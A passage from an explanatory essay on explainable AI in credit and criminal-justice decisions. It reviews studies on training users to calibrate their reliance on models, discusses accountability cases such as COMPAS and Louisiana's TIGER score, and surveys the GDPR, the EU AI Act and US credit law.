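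Expertise doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Goldstein and colleagues cite work by Kaur and others in which data scientists overtrusted and misused both SHAP and a tool for building additive models with readable curves. Bell and colleagues recruited people from the relevant professions, but the teachers were judging students they had never met, and the teachers' mistakes had no consequences for the students.

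Bell and colleagues also cite research by Zejnilović and others on people using such systems at work. Users in an employment service preferred explanations that made no sense to them over no explanation. In a field trial, explanations made people more confident but had a negligible effect on the quality of their decisions. This result, which concerns explanations added to a model's outputs, is close to what Haag found in experiments. Researchers have run far fewer tests of this kind on readable models, even though some hospitals use these models every day.

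A lender running its own test would also find calibrated reliance hard to measure, because it has to know when the model was wrong. If an underwriter overrides a refusal and the borrower defaults, the lender learns that the model was right. But if the underwriter accepts a refusal, nobody learns whether the applicant would have repaid the loan. The lender could count the bad loans its staff approved, but not the good applicants they turned away, unless it also lent to some of the people its model refused.

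## Teaching people when to rely on a model

An underwriter who reads an explanation of one refusal has to start again with the next file. Teaching should give her knowledge she can reuse. For example, if she learns that the lender trained its model almost entirely on salaried people, she can take extra care with every self-employed applicant.

The lender could teach her how learned models work in general, including that they pick up correlations rather than the reasons people default. It could tell her what data went into this model, what outcome it predicts and how it did in tests. It could also describe the applicants for whom the model's predictions tend to be wrong. If her screen shows SHAP charts, it could teach her what the shares do and don't mean.

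### A slide deck for pathologists

For *Hello AI*, Cai, Winter and colleagues (2019) interviewed 21 pathologists before, during and after they saw a neural network's predictions about prostate cancer. Besides the reasons for particular predictions, the pathologists wanted to know in advance what the network was good and bad at, what its designers had optimised it for and whose medical judgement it reflected. They compared this to what they know about a colleague when they ask for a second opinion.

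*Onboarding Materials as Cross-functional Boundary Objects for Developing AI Assistants* (Cai, Winter and colleagues, 2021) describes the training slides that the same team then developed for such a network. Accuracy figures turned out to be of little use, because the pathologists didn't know how often they themselves went wrong on the same kinds of case. So the team compared the network with general pathologists and found that the network was particularly good at telling grade group 1, the mildest, from grade group 2, where pathologists tended to grade too severely. In the slides, the team advised pathologists who were unsure between the two groups to consider the network's answer carefully if it had chosen group 1.

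Twenty pathologists read the slides and then graded biopsies with and without the network, with a short reminder in each of the study's eight weeks. Of the seventeen who answered questions afterwards, nine mentioned the advice. With the network's help, those nine got 78% of cases right and the other eight got 72%. Without the network, the two groups got 71% and 69%, a difference that could easily be chance.

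Remembering the advice may have helped, but the researchers thought of this comparison only afterwards, and people who remember their training may be more attentive in other ways. Everyone saw the slides, so the study can't show how the pathologists would have done without them. But the study lasted for weeks and measured accuracy as well as confidence, so it resembles training at work more closely than the online experiments below do.

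### Practice with feedback

A teacher can let people try a model and show them the results, instead of telling them when to rely on it. Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, tested this on 150 crowd workers, who answered questions about Wikipedia passages. For each question, they could write an answer or press a button to let an AI answer. The researchers sorted the questions into 11 topics, such as music and politics, and simulated the AI so that it was always right on some topics and always wrong on the rest.

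Fifty of the workers practised on nine questions. After each one they saw the correct answer and the AI's, along with two contrasting questions and the words most typical of the topic. They then wrote down a lesson, which they could reread during the test. In the test they could not see the AI's answer before choosing whether to use the AI. Another 50 workers had no practice but could see the AI's answer before they chose, which gave them an advantage.

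The two groups' answers matched the correct ones about equally well, scoring 58.2 out of 100 with practice and 57.6 without. The practised group did better on the questions they answered themselves (67.6 against 57.6), but worse on those they left to the AI (50.7 against 57.8).

Of the 50 people who practised, 25 had written down the right lessons, and they scored 62.8. The other 25 scored 53.5. Their lessons were irrelevant, too narrow or too broad, such as "AI is good at people" when the AI was good at musicians. As with the pathologists, the people who learned the right lessons may have been better at the task anyway. But this AI was always right or always wrong on a given topic, and it's hard to imagine weaknesses that are easier to learn. Half the group still missed the pattern after practising on examples chosen to reveal it.

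Feedback alone was also not enough for most participants. A third group of 50 practised on questions selected with LIME and got feedback, but saw neither the contrasting questions nor the typical words. Only 14 of them wrote the right lessons.

### Lessons about where a model fails

Since so many people drew the wrong lesson, the obvious next step was to write it for them. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, built a program that does this. It needs records of how people do a task alone and of when they choose to follow the AI without any training. The program turns each case into a list of numbers, so that similar cases lie close together, and searches for neighbourhoods where people's habits serve them badly. The value of a neighbourhood $N$ is

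$$G(N) = \sum_{i \in N} \big[\,\text{loss}_i(\text{habit}) - \text{loss}_i(\text{advice})\,\big]$$

Suppose people usually ignore the AI on a group of 40 similar images and get 12 wrong, while the AI gets 5 wrong. Advice to follow the AI on such images has a value of 12 − 5 = 7.

A language model then describes the neighbourhood in words. In one example, its first description was roughly "highways at night", which left out that the highways were empty. The program found counterexamples, including a busy city street at night that was outside the neighbourhood, and the language model added the lack of traffic to its description.

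Each lesson starts with one case from a neighbourhood. The user decides, then learns whether she and the AI were right. Next she reads the description and the advice, and sees how accurate people and the AI are on such cases. She can also look through more examples. At the end she repeats the lessons she got wrong.

In the main test, people had to spot traffic lights in blurred photographs of roads. People alone and the AI alone were each right about 79% of the time. People who used the AI without lessons got 77.2% right, and people who had taken the lessons got 82.6%, a statistically significant difference with about 50 people in each group. Everyone who used the AI had read a card listing its accuracy overall and on several kinds of image, so the lessons helped beyond the information on the card.

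Accepting every answer would have given 79%, so the trained group probably learned something about when to follow the AI, unless practice just made them better at spotting traffic lights. Another group practised with feedback on neighbourhoods found by an older method, without the descriptions. They scored 80.4%, which was not significantly better than the group with no lessons. But they were only 2.2 points below the group with full lessons, and the standard error of that difference is about 1.9 points, so the experiment can't show that the descriptions caused the improvement.

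On a second task, multiple-choice questions from school and university subjects, the lessons did not improve accuracy. People got 75.0% right without them and 74.4% with them. GPT-3.5, the AI in this task, was far better at the questions than the participants and gave a one-sentence reason for each answer. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that these reasons already provided some of the guidance the lessons were meant to give, because some of them indicated that the question couldn't be answered.

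### Telling people a model's limits

A lender may want something quicker than a set of lessons, such as a page about what can go wrong. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tested several versions of a short introduction on 418 members of the British public, who judged an AI's predictions about 15 skin lesions. Each prediction came with a score for how likely the lesion was to be cancer, a reliability score and a saliency map. One group's introduction had no examples. Other groups saw examples of confident predictions, unconfident ones or one of each. A final group saw one of each and was also told that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph slightly could change the prediction a lot.

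People who learned about this weakness trusted the predictions more than people who saw no examples, with average ratings of about 73 and 67 out of 100. They may have taken the warning as a sign of honesty, or they may have felt better informed. But their ratings did not differ significantly from those of people who saw the same mix of examples without the warning, so it is unclear whether the warning itself had any effect.

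Ventura and colleagues also measured how far each person's ratings were from the AI's actual performance. The warned group differed from the group without examples on only three of these six measures of trust. The particular 15 lesions a person happened to see explained far more of the variation in these measures than the introduction they had read. Ratings also got no closer to the AI's actual performance as people went through the cases, understandably, since nobody told them which predictions were right.

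General knowledge about AI didn't seem to matter much either. Participants' scores on a five-question test of it did not predict how much they trusted the AI. However, the test was too unreliable to settle the question, and knowing a few facts about AI is different from taking a course.

The study measured the trust people reported, but they never had to act on a prediction. A lender that trained its staff and surveyed their trust in the model might likewise record a rise from 67 to 73 without learning whether they approved fewer bad loans.

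### Explanations with and without feedback

Teaching and explanation might work best together. An underwriter who sees a chart with every prediction, and later finds out which borrowers repaid, could learn which kinds of chart tend to accompany mistakes. If she never finds out, a chart can only make a prediction more or less persuasive.

*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) looked for this pattern in 74 earlier studies, comparing the joint performance of person and AI with whichever did better alone. When participants got explanations but no feedback on outcomes, the combination did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two. When they got both explanations and feedback, it did 0.30 standard deviations better, although the uncertainty range for that figure includes zero. Without explanations,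 feedback made no clear difference.

These comparisons are between different studies, and none of the 74 studies randomly assigned some participants to receive feedback and others to receive none. Only 24 results combined feedback with explanations, compared with 148 for explanations alone. The pattern is a good reason to run such an experiment, but it can't replace one.

The typical study in this collection lasted for one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback. Berger and colleagues argue that such experiments understate how well people would work with AI if they had a chance to learn. That may be true of jobs with quick and accurate feedback. Lending doesn't provide it, because a loan can take years to go bad and a lender who refuses an applicant never finds out whether that person would have repaid.

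### Answering first

Some designs try to change how people use a model without teaching them about it. For example, an underwriter may have to record her own decision before the software shows her the model's. Ventura and colleagues cite 2021 work by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, who found that such requirements reduce overreliance and can improve the joint performance of person and model, even when people also get explanations.

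The apartment experiments described earlier fit this. When participants had to price each apartment before seeing the model's price, those who could see the model's weights were no longer worse at correcting its mistakes than those who could not.

Requiring the underwriter to assess every file before she sees the model's answer takes more time. Suppose she needs 10 minutes to assess a file and 2 minutes to look over an answer she ends up accepting. If she accepts 70 answers in 100 and assesses the other 30 files herself, the work takes 440 minutes. If she has to assess every file first, it takes at least 1,000. She may also resent a tool that was meant to save her work and doesn't, and start typing in careless first answers. The lender could limit the requirement to large loans, or to the kinds of file the model often misjudges if it knows which those are.

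Committing to an answer can also make people too attached to it. This matters little when the model is mediocre, but when the model is very accurate, the bigger risk is that people override its correct answers.

### Whether education can cure misplaced trust

The argument for teaching users about a model is that people trust models too much or too little because they don't know enough about them. A lesson can correct this only if someone knows where the model fails, users can recognise those cases when they come up, and the lesson remains accurate.

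Finding out where a model fails can be expensive. The pathologists wanted to know how well the network performed on difficult cases such as damaged tissue, but at first Cai and colleagues couldn't tell them. Experts had labelled the training images with cancer grades but hadn't marked these difficulties, and nobody wanted to pay for more labels until the network had stopped improving without them. Different engineers knew about different strange mistakes, such as the network calling half of a single gland cancerous and the other half healthy.

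Software can search for weaknesses, but it may miss most of them. Mozannar and colleagues tested their program on simulated AIs and simulated people whose weak spots the researchers had chosen. It scored 0.02 for the road images and 0.17 for the multiple-choice questions, where 0 is chance and 1 means that it recovered the true groups of cases. The program could still find groups that were useful to teach, as the traffic-light result suggests, but a lender shouldn't treat such a list as complete.

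Even a correct and complete list tells the underwriter about kinds of applicant, when she has to decide about one at a time. Take the earlier example, in which the model gets 80 of 100 files right and she would get 60 right on her own, and suppose that 20 of the files are from self-employed people:

| Applicants | Files | Model right | Underwriter right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salaried | 80 | 70 | 48 |
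| Self-employed | 20 | 10 | 12 |

She learns that the model is poor at judging self-employed people and decides those files herself. She gets 70 + 12 = 82 files right, only two more than if she had accepted all the model's answers. She avoids the model's ten mistakes about self-employed applicants but also loses its ten correct answers about them, because she can't tell which are which. She still accepts its ten mistakes about salaried applicants.

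In-Mind's psychology article *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* makes the same point about very accurate systems. To overrule such a system only when it is wrong, a person would need near-complete knowledge of its mistakes. But some faults have visible signs. For example, a radiologist who has heard about the network that relied on the word "portable" can look for that word on the film.

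According to the article, another reason people wrongly overrule a model is that they want to contribute to decisions they are responsible for, and approving a machine's answers all day doesn't feel like contributing. An underwriter could score full marks on her training and still overrule the model for this reason.

Lessons can also go out of date when the model changes. Suppose the lender retrains its model on more self-employed borrowers, and it now gets 15 of those 20 files right. The underwriter gets 12 right if she keeps deciding them herself, so a rule that used to gain two files in every 100 now loses three. Mozannar and colleagues note that users have to update their idea of a model whenever it changes, though their own experiment kept the AI fixed. The pathologists' network changed partly because of the work on the slides. After hearing that doctors worried most about missed tumours,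 the engineers retuned it to miss fewer. Pathologists using a list of its weaknesses from before that change might have looked for the wrong mistakes.

Education works best when a model changes rarely and has a few well-understood faults that people can recognize in individual cases. Such faults are easier to find in a constrained model, as with the asthma graph. With a black box, the lender has to find them by testing, so it can teach people only about the faults its tests reveal.

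### What training can't change

Training users doesn't improve a bad explanation. An underwriter can learn not to read a SHAP share as the effect of one change, but the chart still doesn't show that effect, so she has to run the model again to find it. Similarly, if a language model's stated reasons leave out a colleague's note, practice at reading those reasons won't reveal it.

Instructions don't always survive contact with the screen, either, as the misread decision trees in the surveys by Bell and colleagues showed.

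The main limitation of training is that it reaches only the people who use the model, and the refused applicant is not one of them. Her chances may improve if an underwriter has learned to distrust the model about cases like hers and has the time and authority to overrule it. If the lender also published a guide to the model's weaknesses, she might recognise her own case in it and learn that the refusal could be a mistake, but she would still have no way to change it.

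## Accountability: checking, contesting and answering for a decision

A refused applicant who knows a model's weaknesses still needs someone who must answer her. Accountability means that an identifiable party must justify a decision to someone who can question it and impose consequences. In the loan case, the lender must justify the refusal, and the applicant, a regulator or a court can question it.

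The duty involves four tasks. Somebody has to establish what information the lender used and how it led to a refusal. Somebody has to judge the decision against a standard, such as the lender's own policy or discrimination law. The applicant needs a way to contest the decision and get it changed if it was wrong. A person or organisation also has to take responsibility for the decision, which may mean paying compensation.

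Different people check, contest and answer for a decision. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable machine learning for public policy*, draw on more than 100 projects with governments and nonprofits and distinguish the developers, the officials who adopt or audit a model, the staff who act on its predictions and the people those decisions affect. They criticize researchers for often designing explanation methods without deciding which group will use them. A chart that helps a developer find a fault may not help an applicant show that her file is wrong.

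### Reconstructing the decision

Washington Monthly's *Code of Silence* (2017), by a lawyer Glenn Rodríguez had written to, describes how he had to reconstruct a parole decision from inside prison. At 16 he took part in an armed robbery in New York State in which a car dealership employee died. Twenty-six years later he had a job and a place to live waiting for him, and he had gone ten years without a disciplinary infraction. In July 2016 the parole board denied him parole, citing his high COMPAS score for prison misconduct.

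COMPAS is a family of scores best known for predicting re-arrest, but New York's version also includes one for misconduct in prison. That score takes a prisoner's behaviour into account twice, through his official disciplinary record and through question 19, where a prison employee answers yes or no to whether he appears to have "notable disciplinary issues". The employee who assessed Rodríguez had ticked yes.

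Rodríguez could see that answer but not how much it counted, because the vendor, Northpointe (now equivant), treats the weights as a trade secret. So he asked other prisoners to show him their results. One man's answers matched his except on question 19. The prison reassessed another man with only that answer changed from yes to no, and his score fell from 8 to 1 on a ten-point scale. This amounted to a counterfactual explanation, but Rodríguez could get it only because he had been in prison long enough to know whom to ask.

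With the lender's point score, the applicant could do the same thing herself in a minute. If the lender recorded the missed payment by mistake, she can remove the points for it and show that the error changed the outcome.

She also has to prove the input was wrong, and an open calculation doesn't help with that. A bank statement can prove whether she made a payment, but Question 19 asks for an opinion, so the employee could have insisted that Rodríguez did appear to have disciplinary issues. Typing errors, which Rudin blames for some wrong COMPAS scores, would have been easier to refute. But if New York had published the weights, somebody might have asked much earlier why one employee's impression could move a score by seven points.

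*The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* acknowledges that incorrect inputs have also made transparent scores wrong. In at least one case, a court released a dangerous man after such an error, and he committed a murder while on bail. The article argues that people find errors more easily in a simple model.

### A simple model kept secret

COMPAS may be fairly simple. In its *Official Response to Science Advances* (2018), equivant objected to researchers' description of COMPAS as using 137 inputs. The company said that the risk assessment uses six, and that most of the others are used to assess what help a person needs. It did not say whether this holds for the misconduct score in New York. In *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020), Rudin, Wang and Coker put the number of inputs at up to 26 for the score that predicts violent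 offences. They also report the company's claim that its model is a logistic regression on a small set of transformed features.

If that is right, COMPAS is not much more complicated than the lender's point score, but this was no use to Rodríguez. The company's guide for practitioners even prints a formula for the violence score, with letters in place of the weights:

$$\begin{aligned}\text{score} = {} & -w_1 \cdot \text{age} - w_2 \cdot \text{age at first arrest} + w_3 \cdot \text{history of violence} \\ & + w_4 \cdot \text{vocation and education} + w_5 \cdot \text{history of noncompliance}\end{aligned}$$

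According to this formula, a person's score falls by the same amount with every year of age. But Rudin and her colleagues found that the relationship between age and score in the Florida data was curved. The company replied that the formula was an informal description and that the guide didn't explain how the model transforms its variables. So a defendant who obtained the weights and applied the formula correctly could still have got the wrong score.

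The company also says that every agency using its scores has full access to the variables and the scoring process. Rudin and colleagues point out that the agency is not the person being scored. A model that a prison department can read may therefore still be a black box to a prisoner.

In January 2022 a law professor at Fordham asked New York's prison department for the formulas, to get "a meaningful explanation" of its parole decisions. The request led to a court case, New York State Courts' *Matter of Rayner v New York State Dept. of Corr*. The vendor joined the case to protect its formulas, and its witness swore that the formulas, the scales and the data used to set them were trade secrets.

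Some states use transparent arithmetic for parole (Brenner et al, 2020), so states don't have to buy secret scores. A vendor can also disclose a model to the people it affects without publishing it. Washington Monthly describes two rival programs that analyse mixed DNA samples. The developer of TrueAllele told courts that showing his source code to the defence would ruin him. The vendor of STRmix, which claims 54% of the American market, lets defendants see its code under a court order that forbids them to share it.

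A lender with a true black box can't give an applicant a table of points, but it can still help her work out why she was refused. If it has kept the version of the model used in her case, it can correct the missed payment in her file and run the model again. This shows whether the error mattered just as well as a point score would, but the lender has to agree to do it and she has to believe the result. A trained employee may catch an error earlier, because someone who knows that question 19 carries a lot of weight has a reason to check the disciplinary record before ticking yes.

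### Judging the decision against a standard

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's permission. COMPAS rated him high risk, and he got six years in prison. Loomis argued that the court had violated his rights by using a score that counted being male against him. The vendor would not reveal how the score used sex, so he couldn't show how much this had hurt him.

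The three-rule list that CORELS found for Florida uses sex explicitly, since its first rule covers only young men. A 19-year-old man could make Loomis's complaint by pointing to that rule, and the court would only have to decide whether using sex in this way is lawful.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected Loomis's claims in 2016, emphasising that the score was advisory and that judges could disregard it. It also required any pre-sentence report that includes a COMPAS score to warn the court in writing that the vendor has withheld how the score weighs its factors. Rudin and colleagues doubt that a judge can treat such a score as advice. Suppose a defendant has just started drug treatment, which the score leaves out. A judge who doesn't know how much his criminal record added to his score can't tell how much the treatment should offset it. She can ignore the score and rely on her own judgement,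 or she can more or less adopt it and let it determine her decision.

Rudin and her colleagues regard an unaided judge as a black box too, and think a judge is harder to correct for bias than a formula, so they don't conclude that courts should give up risk scores.

Post-hoc explanations contribute less to this task. Leonelli observes that they show which features influenced a prediction, but not whether the prediction follows any rule or can be justified under an explicit standard. The applicant may learn that her postcode raised her predicted risk by 0.10. A lawyer would have to judge whether a lender may use postcodes, which often indicate race, but a trained underwriter can at least recognise the question and pass the file on.

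### When the lender chooses the explanation

Unlike a developer looking for faults in her own model, a lender accused of discrimination has a reason to present its model in a good light, and it usually decides how to explain the model. Bordt and colleagues argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve Their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) that when the two sides have opposing interests, the party under scrutiny can choose the explanation method and its settings, and the other side has no agreed correct explanation to compare with the result.

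Suppose the applicant suspects that the model marked her down for her postcode. SHAP might attribute a large share of her risk to the postcode when it compares her with the average applicant. If the lender instead compares her with the average applicant from her own postcode, that share is zero, because everyone in the comparison has the same postcode. The lender could send her the second explanation without giving her a single incorrect number.

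Aïvodji and colleagues showed in 2019 that software can automate this kind of selection. It searches for readable models that closely imitate a black box and keeps one that looks fairer than the black box. A lender might find a hundred short rule lists that agree with its model on 95% of loan applications, and publish one of the few that don't mention postcodes. The public would see a simple, apparently fair rule, while the lender kept using the black box to make decisions.

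Wasserman Rozen, Gilad-Bachrach and Elkin-Koren (2023) reach a similar conclusion from law in *Lost in Translation*. They argue that legal systems ask for reasons to improve decisions, to protect the people affected, and to strengthen the decision-maker's authority, and that explanation tools serve only the last purpose well. Such tools can persuade people to trust a system without making it more trustworthy.

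A lender that uses a constrained model also has a conflict of interest. It may choose, from the readable models that predict about equally well, one that suits it. But it then has to decide by the model it published. If the lender refuses an applicant with 3 points, she can prove that it broke its own rule.

One reply to Bordt and colleagues is that a regulator doesn't need the lender's explanation, because it can test the model directly. For example, it could submit 1,000 pairs of applications that differ only in postcode. If the model rejects 300 applications with one postcode and 240 with the other, the postcode affects its decisions, whatever a SHAP chart shows. The regulator can also compare refusal and default rates across racial groups, which may reveal a problem even if the model uses neither race nor postcode.

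Such a test may need little disclosure. Washington Monthly reports that the company behind PredPol, a program that predicts where crimes will happen, published a general description of its algorithm in 2016, and outside researchers rebuilt the algorithm from that. They applied their version to police records and found that it could make biased policing worse. Even if crime were spread evenly over a city, the program would send officers to areas overrepresented in the records, where they would report more crime and seem to confirm the prediction.

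Testing also has limits. The auditor needs access to the model the lender actually uses and must know which differences to look for. When a federal judge made New York City's medical examiner disclose the source code of its own DNA program, experts soon found an undisclosed function that was likely to help prosecutors. People who had tested only the program's outputs might never have thought to look for it. An audit also shows only a pattern across many applicants. If 60 extra refusals in 1,000 depend on the postcode, the applicant still doesn't know whether hers was one of them.

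### Contesting the decision

Leonelli argues that to contest a decision, a person must be able to examine the reasoning, identify a specific point they disagree with and challenge it. He says post-hoc explanations can't support this, because someone who challenges a LIME or SHAP explanation is challenging a separate program's approximation of the model. The lender can concede that the chart was misleading without reversing the refusal.

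The argument works well against feature attributions and models that imitate other models, but it is weaker against counterfactuals. If the lender tells the applicant that its model would have accepted her without the missed payment, and she proves that she didn't miss one, she is challenging the refusal itself. But a counterfactual gives her no way to object to the rule. She may think that one missed payment shouldn't outweigh ten years of punctual ones, and to argue that, she would need to know how the model weighs them.

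Rodríguez had everything Leonelli asks for except the formula, and he had worked around that. He complained in writing about question 19, and in September the employee responsible for his assessment wrote back that the answer "should be changed" before his next hearing, but nobody changed it. He wrote to lawyers and filed a formal grievance, but in January 2017 he went before the board with the same score. The commissioners paroled him anyway, after he argued that the score didn't represent who he was.

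By then he had found the error and shown that it mattered, and an official had agreed with him in writing. He needed someone with a duty to correct the score by a certain date, not an explanation. A readable model would have made the error easier to find, but it wouldn't have made anyone answer his letters.

Well-trained staff matter more for contesting a decision than for the other tasks, because someone has to hear the challenge. An underwriter who knows which information the model uses can tell an applicant that a new job won't change the score and, if the lender allows it, take the job into account herself.

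### Taking responsibility

A model can't pay compensation or be dismissed, so people have to answer for its decisions. If an applicant is wrongly refused credit, those responsible might be the clerk who entered the missed payment, the credit officer who approved the model or the company that sold it.

A readable model makes it easier to assign blame. If the applicant's points add up correctly but one of the inputs is false, the data is at fault. If the inputs are right but the result is absurd, the fault lies with whoever approved the points. Leonelli complains that post-hoc methods don't make explicit who is responsible, and he proposes that named authorities approve each change to the model. That is good practice, but it is separate from whether the model is readable, since a lender could require the same approval for a black box or publish a point score that nobody had approved.

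Wasserman Rozen and colleagues argue that having to give reasons makes a human official more careful, because she expects others to judge her, and that it has no such effect on a model. This is true, but the duty to give reasons can still affect the people who design and approve the model. A credit officer may think harder about how many points a model gives each factor if she knows that applicants will see them. If a program writes the reasons afterward, she never has to defend the model's logic to anyone.

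An explanation may also change whom the staff blame. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Unveiling the hidden layer*. They asked 200 people to judge, with help from an AI, whether each of twelve used cars was worth more than $15,000. About half of the participants also saw SHAP explanations. The researchers altered the data so that the AI was right only half the time, and gave no feedback. Afterwards, participants rated how transparent and competent the AI was and how responsible it was for the outcomes.

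People who found the AI more transparent also held it more responsible, and those who did had more often switched from a correct answer to the AI's wrong one. The researchers conclude that explanations can shift responsibility onto the AI and so encourage overreliance. An underwriter who feels that the AI's explanation already justifies a refusal may see less need to justify it herself.

But the experiment randomised only the explanations. These had a correlation of 0.10 with the responsibility ratings and 0.105 with following wrong advice. With 200 people, either figure could easily be due to chance. The stronger links are between answers the same people gave in one questionnaire after the task. People who had followed the AI might well blame it afterwards, so the influence could run the other way. Overall, people who found the AI transparent followed both its right and wrong advice more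 often, by almost the same amount.

The stakes were also low, and nobody had to defend a decision to a customer. Matschak and colleagues suggest telling users that the final decision is theirs and requiring them to give a reason when they switch to the AI's answer. A lender could do both cheaply and would then have a record of who decided and why.

### European law

Two European laws cover the loan case. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018, and the AI Act is coming into effect in stages. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers refusals of credit. Their main duties correspond to different approaches:

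| Legal duty | What the lender must provide | What would help it comply |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | Meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision | A counterfactual, or a readable score worked through for the applicant |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Human intervention and a chance to contest the decision | A trained employee who can change it |
| AI Act, Article 4 | AI literacy among staff | User education |
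| AI Act, Article 13 | A system whose output its staff can interpret | A constrained model, or post-hoc explanations with instructions |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Effective human oversight | User education and the authority to override |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The AI's role and the main elements of the decision | A constrained model or a faithful post-hoc explanation |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | The specific reasons for a refusal | A constrained model, or attributions that the lender has checked |

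Article 22 of the GDPR restricts significant decisions based solely on automated processing. It may still apply when a lender has an underwriter glance at each score. In 2023 the EU Court of Justice held, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

The court explained the right to information in February 2025, in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment, and she wanted to know how the assessment worked. The court held that she was entitled to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The court said it might be enough to tell her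 how far different data would have changed the result.

That last suggestion is close to a counterfactual explanation. A SHAP chart doesn't suit it well, because the shares don't show how a change in the data would affect the decision. Simply sending the applicant a readable model might not be enough either, if the model is a decision tree with 4,096 leaves. A three-line point table with her own points filled in would probably be enough.

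The court also ruled that a company claiming a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's. National law can't impose a blanket ban on access to trade secrets. If Rodríguez's score had come from a European credit agency, someone independent could have examined the weights.

The AI Act treats systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those that detect fraud. Articles 13 and 14 were due to apply to credit scoring from August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force in July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for credit scoring and 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as machinery (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). Article 86 is in a different part of the Act, but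 it applies only to systems classed as high-risk, so it will probably have little effect before the new dates.

Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its limits, watch for overreliance on it, and disregard or reverse its output. Article 26 requires the lender to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. None of the other laws makes it as clear that training achieves little if the underwriter can't overrule the model.

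The more general duty to train staff is less firm. Article 4, as adopted in 2024, required companies to take measures to ensure sufficient AI literacy among their staff. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed that governments instead encourage companies to do this. Neither wording would give the refused applicant any information.

### American credit law

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses someone credit must give her the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. It can't just say that her score was too low.

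The official commentary on Regulation B says a lender can find these reasons in a scoring system by looking for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of all applicants, or below the average of those who only just passed. The lender can also use another method that gives substantially similar results. The same choice of reference changed the SHAP shares, but here the regulator has limited it, so a lender would struggle to justify comparing the applicant only with her neighbours.

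The lender's reasons can still lack detail. The commentary says that giving more than four is unlikely to help the applicant, and that the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against her. A letter that reads "missed payment, card balances" would probably comply, but it wouldn't tell her whether fixing either problem would get her the loan.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency in charge of these rules, applied them to algorithms in two circulars. In 2022, it stated that lenders can't use a model so complex that they can't give specific and accurate reasons for its decisions, and that lenders relying on post-hoc explanations must be able to check their accuracy. In 2023, it warned lenders against ticking the nearest reason on a sample form when the real reason was different. The bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025. Circulars only interpret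 the law, so withdrawing one doesn't remove the duty to give specific reasons, which comes from the Act and the regulation.

None of these laws expressly requires a constrained model. American credit law comes closest, because it bars lenders from refusing people with a black box if they can't get accurate reasons from it. But a lender can keep the black box if it can show that its post-hoc reasons are accurate. Article 13 of the AI Act similarly requires output that staff can interpret but doesn't specify how to achieve this. A constrained model makes it easier to meet these duties and prove compliance, so a lender's lawyers may still prefer one.

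### Explained decisions that nobody can change

A fully explainable rule can still be illegal discrimination. If a lender refused everyone from three named postcodes, any applicant could read the rule, check whether it applied to her and predict every future refusal. Being able to read the rule would help a refused applicant prove discrimination in court, but only if a law forbids the rule and she can afford to sue.

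A well-informed official may also have no power to depart from a score. ProPublica reports that Louisiana's prison department and university researchers developed a risk score called TIGER. One of its creators says they meant it to identify prisoners who needed counselling or job training. In 2018, the parole board began to consider the scores alongside other evidence. Under a law passed in 2024, only prisoners rated low risk can have a parole hearing.

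Calvin Alexander, who is 70, nearly blind and in a wheelchair, had taken the classes the board wanted. Two months before his hearing, he got a letter saying his moderate score made him ineligible for parole. He says he has no idea how the score works, so TIGER is not an example of a rule that the people affected can read. But a complete explanation would hardly have helped him. Most of the factors, such as age at first arrest and earlier parole violations, are in the past, and the score does not count anything a prisoner has done to reform. About 13,000 people in Louisiana's prisons have moderate or high ratings, although not all of them would otherwise be eligible for parole.

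It is also hard to find anyone who answers for the result. The score's creator says the state is misusing it. The senator who wrote the bill and the prison department wouldn't give interviews, and the board doesn't let its members comment on the use of the score.

Alonzo Allen had the same score as Alexander and a similar criminal history when he came before the board in 2021. A board member asked him whether the instrument might be wrong. Allen said it was, his warden described how hard he had worked, and the board voted unanimously to release him. The board can no longer hold such a hearing for a prisoner with his score.
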